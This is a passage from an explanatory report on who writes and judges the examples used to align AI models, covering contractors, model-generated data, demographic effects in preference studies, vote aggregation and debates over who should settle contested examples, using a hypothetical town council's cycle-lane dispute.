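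Developers also pay for professional expertise. Mercor describes its contractors as experts hired for their judgment, and clinicians have written answers for ChatGPT. Journalists do this work too. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a reporter who has worked for Meta and compares AI to a car and humans to its fuel. A journalist may well write a fairer account of a local dispute than a hurried generalist would. But journalists also have professional habits, such as quoting an opponent for every supporter, and the model could learn these as the normal way to answer.

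### When a model writes the examples

A model can write examples faster than even ten thousand contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) outlines the usual way to replace the contractors. A developer writes the objectives a model should meet into its prompt, so that its answers fit them. Training software then contrasts these answers with ones the model gave without the objectives, and adjusts the weights to favour the first kind. This takes the place of preference comparisons in which a person ranks each pair. The seed method described earlier differs mainly in starting from a few examples instead of a statement of principles.

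With either method, human influence shifts to whoever writes the starting material. While a contractor who misjudges a comparison affects only that comparison, a person who drafts a principle affects every example the model writes from it, including examples on subjects the drafter never considered.

Anthropic's constitution is the best-known case. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, was the primary author of the version published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah and other colleagues wrote or revised parts of it, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Claude then uses the document to produce training material: conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. This kind of process produced the advice set that sharply cut misbehaviour in Claude.

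A small group of employees thus wrote the constitution, from which Claude's training examples on values largely derive. Anyone can read it, unlike most instructions given to contractors. It is harder to find out how Claude applied it. If the constitution calls for balance on political questions, Claude still has to decide, example by example, whether a question about a cycle lane is political.

Even people who work on AI find it difficult to write good seed examples. Candello and colleagues ran the IBM workshop online with 20 participants, including research scientists, software engineers, interns and managers from Brazil, the United States, Britain and Switzerland. It consisted of two one-hour sessions in English, a week apart. In the first, four teams wrote questions on topics such as finance, health and customer care, aiming for ten per team. The organisers derived new prompts from these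 questions. In the second, each team received ten of the prompts and one value (fairness, safety, productivity or explainability) to guide its bad answers, critiques and good answers.

Participants found it hard to judge an answer by one value when it raised several. Some could not think of a convincing bad answer without more context, and moderators suggested giving them scenarios or a talk on how to think like a hacker. Participants also got tired from switching between tasks. They could use a language model to draft their answers, but struggled to rephrase its lengthy output. The moderators later considered keeping only what humans had written.

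The mix of countries helped participants notice, while writing health questions, that a medicine may be legal in one country and banned in another. The researchers proposed treating the country and the medicine as blanks that software could fill in to suit each place. This works when the right answer depends on local law, but it would not work for Harbour Street, where neighbours under the same law disagree. One moderator suggested letting the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" coexist and having participants apply them to their own answers, which looks more useful for cases like that.

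The workshop was a pilot inside one company, and its participants produced a few dozen examples at most. They had trained moderators and time to talk, which the contractors in the union's survey mostly lack. They still found the task very hard, which suggests that a lone curator writing twenty seeds in an afternoon will settle many disputed points without noticing them.

### Deployers that build their own sets

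Deployers can write their own examples instead of accepting the developer's. As a public broadcaster, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation had a particular reason to try. In *ABC Align*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2024) imagine a member of the public asking why the broadcaster's model gave a biased answer and being told it had learned from Reddit threads. They instead drew on the broadcaster's own journalism and its published AI Principles, which include commitments to accuracy and to mitigating bias.

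They built the set in four steps:

1. They collected news articles, which already complied with the broadcaster's editorial standards.
2. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote a complex question and a reasoned answer based on each article.
3. The same model rewrote each answer to fit the AI Principles better. Its prompt contained the principles and two question-and-answer pairs that people at the broadcaster had reviewed.
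4. It also rewrote each answer to violate the principles, which gave the training software a rejected answer to set against the preferred one.

The result was 897 samples. After training on them, a small model from Meta scored 23.5% higher, in relative terms, on a test of truthfulness. It also scored 5.2% higher than Meta's own fine-tuned version, for which Meta had used more than ten million human-annotated examples. However, Meta's version did significantly better on a test of social bias, and the researchers concluded that larger and more varied preference data would probably help there.

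Those tests are weak evidence of whether the broadcaster's editors would approve of the answers. The bias test uses categories from a US government agency, as Seneque and colleagues point out, and neither test covers the disputes on which an Australian newsroom has to choose its words. The editors played a small part because labelling even a modest sample would have taken too much of their time. Instead, an American company's model generated both the good answers and the bad ones, and its output determined what counted as breaking an Australian broadcaster's principles.

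A council could use the same method with its committee reports, a page of principles and two approved answers, and have several hundred comparisons within days. It could truthfully call the set its own, but unless someone at the council read the comparisons, its views on Harbour Street would reach the assistant only through a model's interpretation. Outsiders could not check the comparisons either if the council followed the broadcaster's example. Seneque and colleagues published their prompts but kept the data private, partly so that no one would confuse it with the journalism it was based on.

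### What developers do not disclose

The large developers reveal less about who writes their examples than the open projects do. Chalkidis used ten questions to examine the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The documents mostly describe the form of the human judgments, such as comparisons or ratings. They give limited information about how the companies selected and trained annotators, or how the annotators' backgrounds might have influenced their choices. The developers also document poorly how they chose prompts and filtered data.

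The same survey found that it was often unclear who had decided on a model's objectives, and that developers rarely specified which objective should take priority when two conflict. The second gap is more serious for contested examples. A contractor told to be both helpful and harmless has to guess whether a blunt recommendation on Harbour Street is helpful advice or harmful bias, and different contractors will guess differently. Anthropic's 2026 constitution has since made it clearer who decided on Claude's objectives by crediting its authors, but it doesn't identify the people who review Claude's answers.

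Companies have disclosed less about these workers as the workforce has grown. In 2022 OpenAI published its contractors' nationalities, ages and education, described how it had tested them, and included extracts from their instructions. Outsiders know about the thousands who do the work in 2026 largely from leaked documents and from contractors who spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press.

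## Do the authors' culture and politics show in the model?

They do, but the differences in experiments so far are modest. How a curator combines people's judgments, and which answers people can choose between, can matter as much as who the people are.

A fair test keeps the questions, the candidate answers and the base model the same, and changes only whose judgments the model is trained on. Comparing two companies' models isn't a fair test, because the companies also use different pretraining data, instructions and methods.

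### The same answers, judged by different people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came close to such a test. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. An open model without safety filtering wrote the answers, some of them under instructions to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so the answers differed in outlook.

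Each participant read five of the 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping. Participants gave 27,375 ratings in total, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. About three people rated each pair, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

Some of the disagreement tracked participants' gender, politics and race. Men were less likely than women to call an answer toxic or stereotyped. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call an answer emotionally aware, as were Black participants compared with white participants. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness. These percentages are differences in odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. If half of women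 would call an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of white participants would call an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. For each comparison, they trained two versions of every model, one on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for both. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

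| Whose ratings | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Average difference between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals or conservatives | Share of answers that are emotionally aware | 4.9 percentage points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White or Black participants | Share of answers that are emotionally aware | 4.6 percentage points higher with white participants' ratings |
| Women or men | Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |

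The raters' views therefore influenced the models, but the effects were small and narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

Black and conservative participants had rated emotional awareness more generously, yet the models that learned from them scored lower on it. Perhaps models learn less about what to avoid from lenient ratings. Or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as white or liberal participants would, in which case the lower-scoring models learned a different standard, not necessarily a worse one. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but their own culture and politics may have influenced their judgments too.

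The groups also can't have rated exactly the same answers, because the study's 138 Black participants supplied about 690 ratings per scale, too few to cover 1,761 pairs. Some of the difference may therefore come from which answers each group rated. The effect's consistency across seven models doesn't rule this out, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings.

### Authors in different countries

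The United States and Germany are both rich and Western, which may be why nationality made no difference. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, covered a wider range of countries by using a large international survey of values. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of age, sex and education. Language models, rather than the respondents, then used each person's survey answers to write the examples, each a realistic dilemma with one reply that fitted the person's views and one that didn't.

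The researchers trained a separate copy of the same Llama model on the examples from each country (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), then gave each copy 900 new dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural scales, on which an earlier study of middle managers had scored each country. Training brought every copy closer to its country's profile, reducing the average gap by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the gap by at most 6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

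Evaluators in three of the countries compared an answer from the trained model with one from the original. Those in India picked the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time, and those in Japan 71%. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be chance. The researchers had chosen the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the change would probably be harder to notice in everyday use.

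Even so, the five copies remained far more alike than the five countries are. They kept about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, or 30% when the researchers fine-tuned on demonstrations instead of comparisons. Scores on the scale for equality between the sexes barely changed on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the safety norms already in the model may explain this. A deployer who fine-tunes a finished assistant on local examples will therefore probably adjust the developer's values somewhat rather than replace them.

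This test is less controlled than Ali and colleagues' because the dilemmas also differed from country to country. A model trained on the Indian examples learned about Indian situations as well as Indian opinions.

An author's culture can also show in the writing, before any model learns from it. In *Lessons Without Borders* (2026), people read story summaries in their own language and chose between two morals. Across 14 languages and more than 2,100 choices, they slightly preferred morals by people from their own region and language, but whether the moral suited the story mattered more. Readers also consistently preferred morals from language models to morals from people of any culture, so a curator who picked the most popular examples might end up with few written by people.

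People within one country also have different standards. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested a model adapted to talk to children in four countries. Three annotators from each country compared its answers with another model's. Overall, they preferred the adapted model in all four countries, but they agreed with one another more in some countries than in others. With three annotators per country, replacing one could have changed the result noticeably.

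A model also doesn't necessarily pick up the politics that people associate with a place. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes fine-tuning one version of a model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other, with no clear lean either way.

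### The answers people get to choose from

Two large preference datasets show where people disagree about AI answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people talk to 21 models and rate the replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built the Community Alignment dataset at Meta.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
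|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |
| Source of the first answers | Up to four of 21 models, each answering separately | One model asked for three different answers, plus a default answer |

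PRISM covers 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants came from the United States or Britain, according to Agarwal and colleagues, and over 65% were white. Kirk and colleagues did set out to find disagreement, though. They asked each person for two conversations about any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 out of 100 and a wide spread. Differences remained even among people who asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Rankings of the models also depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than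 it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. They drew panels from their American sample, gave each panel the model it rated highest, and looked at how other people had rated that model. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than the models mixed panels chose. All-white panels' choices gave slightly higher average satisfaction than mixed panels' choices, so a curator who checked only the average would have preferred an all-white panel, even though non-white people were worse off.

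No panel could have pleased everyone. People chose even the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time when it was one of four.

All these choices were limited to what the models offered. To find out how much that leaves out, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from their five countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, they prepared three answers, one balanced and the others at opposite ends of a scale of values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Participants could choose any of the three or a standard answer from a Llama model.

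In every country, preferences centred on the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly towards one end or the other of both scales. The 21 models tested were far more uniform. In English, nearly all of their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

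This uniformity limits what preference comparisons can record. Developers usually generate the candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned traditional. Suppose an annotator who has lost a parent wants words of faith, but all four condolences are secular. The annotator has to pick one of them, so the dataset records a preference for secular condolence.

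To fix this, they asked one model for all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned towards a particular value on the usual sets beat their original versions about half the time, roughly what chance would give, while those trained on the new sets won about 70 to 90% of the time. One model prompted this way was more useful than 21 models answering separately. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so these experiments show what a model could learn from such sets but not how consistently people would choose.

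The council could therefore recruit a perfectly representative group of residents and still learn little about Harbour Street if every candidate answer opens with cyclists' safety and mentions the shops in the last line. Ali and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having their model answer from several points of view.

### Are demographic groups the right groups?

Choosing annotators by age, sex or ethnicity is a good way to capture a range of values only if those traits predict what people value. Ali and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that they do. When members of the same group rated toxicity, their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned from women who often disagreed with one another.

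Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, looked for something more predictive. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. This description is the person's value profile. A second model reads the profile and predicts how the same person rated other items. The researchers measured how much any description of a person helps by how far it reduces the prediction error:

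$$I(R \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

Here *Y* is the rating, *X* is the item and *R* is the information the model has about the rater. *H* is the average error on people whose ratings were not in the training data.

Demographic details generally helped very little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a great deal. Value profiles beat demographics in the other four datasets that had both. In all four larger datasets, the profiles also kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they came from.

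The researchers then sorted people into a few clusters, each with one shared profile. In a dataset of toxicity ratings, two clusters predicted people's answers better than their countries did. One cluster tolerated offensive language and the other was sensitive to possible harm. When the researchers used four clusters instead, each demographic group was spread almost evenly among them. In the political survey, by contrast, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the software was given no information about anyone's politics. Taylor Sorensen's University of Washington thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), concludes that such clusters predict answers far better than demographic groupings of the same size.

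The comparison favours value profiles somewhat, because each profile comes from ratings of the same kind as those it predicts. A curator also can't recruit by value profile until people have rated something, but a trial batch would solve that. OpenAI used one in 2022 to find contractors who agreed with its researchers, and the council could use one to find residents who disagree with each other about streets. Balancing annotators by age and sex might not find them, because ten people chosen that way might all be drivers with much the same view of Harbour Street.

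But a group can be worth including even when membership doesn't help predict people's answers. Suppose the town's wheelchair users are as divided over the cycle lane as everybody else, so knowing that an annotator uses a wheelchair doesn't help predict that person's answer. If the assistant keeps describing the parking spaces as a convenience for motorists, the wheelchair users who need those spaces to reach the pharmacy will still suffer most from the mistake, and they are probably the most likely to notice it.

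Sorensen and colleagues accept this point but still see reason to collect demographic information, to check that all groups are represented and that a model doesn't serve some of them worse. Kirk and colleagues' all-white panels show what can happen without such checks. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people's position in society may affect how well they can define harm. That is a good reason to consult those who are well placed to do so, whether or not their position also gives them a right to decide. The council could recruit people with a range of values and make sure they include those most exposed to errors.

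### How a majority vote removes a minority

Even a carefully recruited minority can vanish when the curator combines the votes. Suppose 30% of residents think answers about Harbour Street should give shopkeepers' losses as much space as cyclists' safety, and 70% think safety should come first. The council draws an odd number of annotators, *n*, at random for each item and records the answer that most of them prefer. The minority's answer wins with probability

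$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{\,n-k}$$

With three annotators, the minority wins about 22% of the time, when either exactly two of them share its view (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189) or all three do (0.3³ = 0.027). The table gives other panel sizes. Its last column shows how far the minority's share of the panel typically is from the true 30% (one standard deviation).

| Annotators per item | Items on which the minority's answer wins | Typical error in the minority's share |
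|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46 points |
| 3 | 22% | 26 points |
| 5 | 16% | 20 points |
| 15 | 5% | 12 points |
| 25 | 2% | 9 points |

Curators normally add annotators to improve quality. A larger panel identifies the majority's view more reliably, but a majority vote records only that view. If three residents in ten disagree with the majority, about 216 of 1,000 similar items would carry the minority's answer with three annotators, and about 50 with fifteen. The second set would give a model very little evidence of the disagreement.

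Small panels are a poor way to protect the minority. The minority wins its 216 items by chance, so the set would contain contradictory answers to similar questions, which would look like mistakes. The calculation also assumes random recruitment. If the council advertised through a cycling club and only 10% of its annotators held the minority view, they would win less than 3% of items even with panels of three.

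Storing the proportions reverses the effect of adding annotators. The minority's average share is 30% at every panel size, and each item's figure becomes more accurate as the panel grows. But a proportion doesn't show who disagreed. Three dissenters out of ten could be the same three people every time, which suggests a consistent outlook, or a different three each time, which may only mean that the questions were close or the work was careless. To tell these cases apart, the council would need to keep each vote with a code for the person who cast it, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

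Ali and colleagues tested whether the way ratings are combined changes the model. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings, handled in five ways, and measured how much each version reduced toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | 0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | 0.158 |
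| Kept one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, though part of the advantage may come from giving the models about three times as many ratings to learn from. Averaging is a more informative comparison with majority voting because both leave one rating per answer. It worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average gives a dissenter some influence: if two people rate an answer's toxicity 3 out of 5 and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 3 but the average rounds to 4. The loss in this experiment therefore came mainly from ignoring outvoted raters, and less from combining ratings.

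Majority voting did little better than using one person's rating, perhaps because three people choosing among five ratings often tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. Requiring unanimity did worst, but it also discarded about six answers in seven.

How the ratings were scaled and combined affected toxicity more than the sex of the raters. Replacing men's ratings with women's lowered toxicity by 0.035, while using the full set of ratings instead of majority votes lowered it by 0.084. Converting the five-point scale to yes or no raised it by 0.044. A council that considered only whom to recruit could easily overlook these decisions, and its software supplier might make them by default.

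Some disagreement is noise. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. One way to separate noise from information is to test whether the disagreement is predictable, since a person's other ratings should not help predict random slips. Sorensen and colleagues found that a person's earlier ratings significantly improved predictions of later ones in all four of their larger datasets, so at least part of the disagreement reflected lasting differences between people.

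If two annotators disagree about a fact, the curator should look it up and correct the example, but if they disagree about a matter of judgment, the curator should record both views.

Recording both doesn't ensure that the model will reflect both. A reward model trained on a 70–30 split still gives the majority's answer the higher score. Sorensen found that current instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, narrows the range of their answers even when a question has many valid ones. The thesis proposes an alternative, Spectrum Tuning, which trains models on more than 40 datasets that call for varied answers. It improved both the variety of the models' answers and their ability to follow instructions. But even if a model could reproduce the town's opinions exactly, the council would still have to choose how its assistant should answer. The assistant could take the majority's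 side, explain both sides, or give seven residents in ten an answer that puts safety first and the other three an answer that gives the shops equal space.

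## Who has the right to settle contested examples?

No one has a good claim to settle every contested example. The council could leave its Harbour Street examples to the company that built the model, to traffic engineers, to a panel of residents, to the shopkeepers and cyclists who use the street, or to its own staff, and the national government may also want a say. Each has a strong argument for some kinds of example and a weak one for others. When an annotator ranks two answers, the same ranking can be an instruction carried out, a piece of testimony or a vote, so it helps to ask which it is before comparing these arguments.

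### Three roles for annotators

Coyne names three roles that annotators can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, they report facts they are in a position to know, about the world or about what their community thinks. In the authority role, they have some right to decide because of who they are, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is wrong.

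The difference matters most when the two sides disagree. Suppose the council's communications officer likes a sample answer about Harbour Street and eight of ten annotators reject it. If the annotators' role is to extend the officer's judgment, the officer can simply overrule them. If their judgments count as evidence, the officer has a reason to reconsider but may still conclude that they are wrong. If they have authority, the council should drop the answer.

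Being hired to annotate does not by itself give anyone the authority to settle contested examples. Coyne suggests that annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the organisation running the process consents to it. They then work like a small legislature. Governments already make similar arrangements when they set up independent agencies that can decide against them.

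Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits our policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people here find this offensive? | Should the system be able to give this answer? |
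| How to check the work | Compare it with the designers' own answers, or annotators with one another | Compare annotators with one another | Neither comparison is suitable | Neither comparison is suitable |
| How to combine judgments | One winning answer is usually enough | One winning answer is usually enough | Record the proportions | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

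Many projects never tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI's 2022 instruction to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could be read as a request to apply company policy, personal conscience or community standards. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though nobody seems to have tested the idea by changing only the instructions.

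Someone must still have the right to settle contested examples when a model replaces the annotators. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that RLHF and written constitutions are ways of getting values into a model, and that neither determines whose values they should be. Experts or the public could write the constitution or rank the answers.

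### Why authority and extension cannot be mixed

Annotators who are meant to extend the designers' judgment must not be independent of the designers, so it is sensible to choose people who agree with the designers, train them on the designers' worked examples and overrule them when they stray. But each of these practices destroys the annotators' authority to settle contested examples, because that authority requires independence from the designers.

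Suppose the council picks 30 residents by lot, drops six whose trial rankings differ from the officer's, and announces that residents have chosen the assistant's answers. The remaining 24 no longer represent the town and are unlikely to produce a result the officer dislikes. Coyne calls this misattribution. The organisation describes one role publicly and uses another, so responsibility appears to have moved when it hasn't. OpenAI was at least open about whose preferences its InstructGPT contractors served.

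One might object that no panel is independent, since somebody has to choose the questions and the method of counting. Coyne replies that designers can make those choices and then leave the panel to decide without interference. This works only if the earlier choices leave the panel something to decide. For example, an organisation that lets a representative panel choose only among four secular messages of condolence has kept most of the power for itself, however carefully it counts the votes.

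The other combinations are less troublesome. Evidence and authority can support each other. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because jurors tend to reach the truth and because the court selected them at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's view.

### Four questions for the council

Coyne recommends separating the questions and giving each kind its own annotators, instructions and method of counting. These choices depend mainly on what makes an answer right. The table applies the advice to four questions that might need to be settled in the council's examples.

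| Question | Kind of question | Role Coyne recommends | What the council would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant be chatty or formal? | Style | Extension, perhaps with evidence of what users like | Let its communications staff decide |
| When a resident reports a slur painted on a wall, should the assistant repeat the word in its reply? | Offensiveness | Evidence about the community's views | Survey residents and keep the proportions |
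| Can a fire engine still get through once the cycle lane is built? | Factual accuracy | Evidence about facts | Ask the fire service |
| Should the assistant recommend the lane, set out both sides or decline to discuss it? | Political controversy | Authority | Convene a representative panel and accept its decision |

The second row involves two questions. A proportional survey is suited to finding out what the town finds offensive, but Coyne's argument supports using a diverse group to learn whom the word would hurt. That group should include the people the word insults, who may be one resident in fifty.

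Coyne's own example of political controversy also mixes a question of fact with a question of authority. The example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne acknowledges that who won is an objective fact, but assigns the question to a representative body because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. It seems better to let evidence settle what is true and let the body decide only whether the assistant should discuss the subject. A panel of residents could then tell the assistant not to discuss the dispute over Harbour Street, but could not tell it to give the wrong number of collisions.

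Somebody still has to sort the questions, and that takes judgment. Whether the street "loses" parking or "gains" a lane could be treated as a point of style and left to the communications staff, but shopkeepers might call it the most political word in the answer. Coyne accepts that conflicts between values raise the same three options again, so the method narrows the dispute over who decides but doesn't end it.

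### The developer

A company has a stake in how its model talks to people. Coyne argues that the company's ownership of the model, its reputation and perhaps its interest in free speech support the extension role fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and slightly elsewhere. Another argument is that a developer that makes every decision cannot blame anyone else for the result, as it partly could if it deferred to annotators.

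But a developer's employees are few, and the model's users did not choose them. A reader who dislikes a newspaper owner's opinions can buy another paper, but a model's users can do the same only if they have real alternatives. All six model families in Chalkidis's survey pursue the same three broad aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models gave strikingly similar answers on questions of value. Some users also cannot choose their assistant, such as a resident with a question for the council.

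Owning a model therefore gives a developer good grounds for deciding that it should be brisk or cheerful, but much weaker grounds for deciding on a town's behalf whether the cycle lane deserves a recommendation.

### Domain experts

Members of a profession that has studied a question can notice errors that the developer and the public would miss. OpenAI relied on such expertise when it changed how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped by writing ideal answers, analysing or rating models' answers, or advising on the approach.

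Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to serious cases. They judged that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the kind of case. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable.

The clinicians agreed 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors did when they ranked ordinary answers in 2022, although the tasks were different. How impressive 71% is depends on how many answers the clinicians approved. Two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly better than chance.

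Some of the disagreement may be about medicine, and more research could reduce it, but some is probably about values. One of OpenAI's sample conversations begins with a user who likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model answers warmly, then explains that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, not to replace them. A psychologist may know whether withdrawing from other people tends to make patients worse, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether the model should nudge a contented recluse towards company. OpenAI wrote the guides that define ideal and undesired behaviour and had outside experts review them, so the clinicians were working largely within the company's framework.

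Experts can still contribute a great deal without having the last word. Steingrüber and Baum divide deciding what an AI should do into three steps: finding the relevant considerations, judging how much each one counts, and combining them. They suggest that the public could list the considerations and experts could then add any that are missing. On Harbour Street, a fire officer might point out that parked cars already stop the fire engine from turning into a side street, which no resident had mentioned. But the officer would have no special standing on how much a shopkeeper's trade should count.

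Some people propose relying on experts for the second step as well, by consulting moral philosophers or applying their theories. But philosophers disagree about what is right, whether moral questions have correct answers, and how anyone could discover them.

### A representative public

This disagreement leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. If someone could prove that safety outweighs trade on Harbour Street, the council could defend its examples with the proof. Nobody can, so supporters of a democratic approach offer a political justification instead, arguing that the answer is acceptable because the people who have to live with it had a say.

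Some supporters also expect the public to make better decisions, citing Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes between a right and a wrong option. If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 25 people is right about 85% of the time, and among 101 people about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2% of the time. These figures also assume that voters judge independently, which isn't true of voters who all read the same local newspaper.

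Steingrüber and Baum further object that a panel of experts could use the same theorem in its own favor, and that the theorem assumes one option is correct. That assumption fits badly with a case for democracy that starts from uncertainty about whether there is a correct answer. The theorem may support asking 101 people whether an answer is accurate, but it is little help in deciding whether cyclists matter more than shops.

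They find more promise in the argument that alignment can coerce people, and that coercion needs their consent or something like it. For this argument to favour the public over experts, four things have to be true: a model's alignment can really coerce its users, the coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and experts have no other way to prevent the problem. The first is doubtful for an assistant that leans towards the cycle lane, since residents can ignore it, but much more plausible for one that decides appeals against parking fines.

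In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) rejects calls for wider and deeper public participation in AI for five reasons: AI does not create a demand for legitimacy that participation would meet; participation duplicates existing institutions; it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice; it is morally short-sighted and creates its own oversights; and it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

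Much of this fits the council, which residents already elect and which already holds consultations on street schemes. A second body to vote on sample answers might attract the same few people who attend every planning meeting, while a single parent who works evenings would have no more influence than before. It might be better to make the officer who edits the examples answer to an elected committee.

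Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply to several of the objections. Against the duplication objection, they argue that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that voters had decided to replace translators with machines. They also cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants developed algorithms within their own discretion, without a policy choice by elected politicians. The officer writing examples about Harbour Street is in much the same position, because residents voted for councillors who may never have seen the examples.

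On resources, Wielinga and Buijsman largely concede the point and propose paying participants. On remedies, they think a process that gives oppressed groups effective representation is likely to reduce discrimination, though they present this as plausible, not as a finding. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, while allowing that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

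The cost objection is the hardest to answer, but it applies mostly to using a panel for every decision. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, consider democratic processes particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. By that reasoning, the council could reserve its panel for a few questions that divide the town and let its staff decide on the chatty greeting.

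### The people most affected

A representative panel of 30 might include no one who owns a shop on Harbour Street and no one who uses a wheelchair. Wielinga and Buijsman's own argument for participation starts with such people. It draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others can determine their actions, or the conditions in which they act, and they have no control in return. People whose lives are shaped by a system should therefore have some control over it, even if listening to them does not improve the results.

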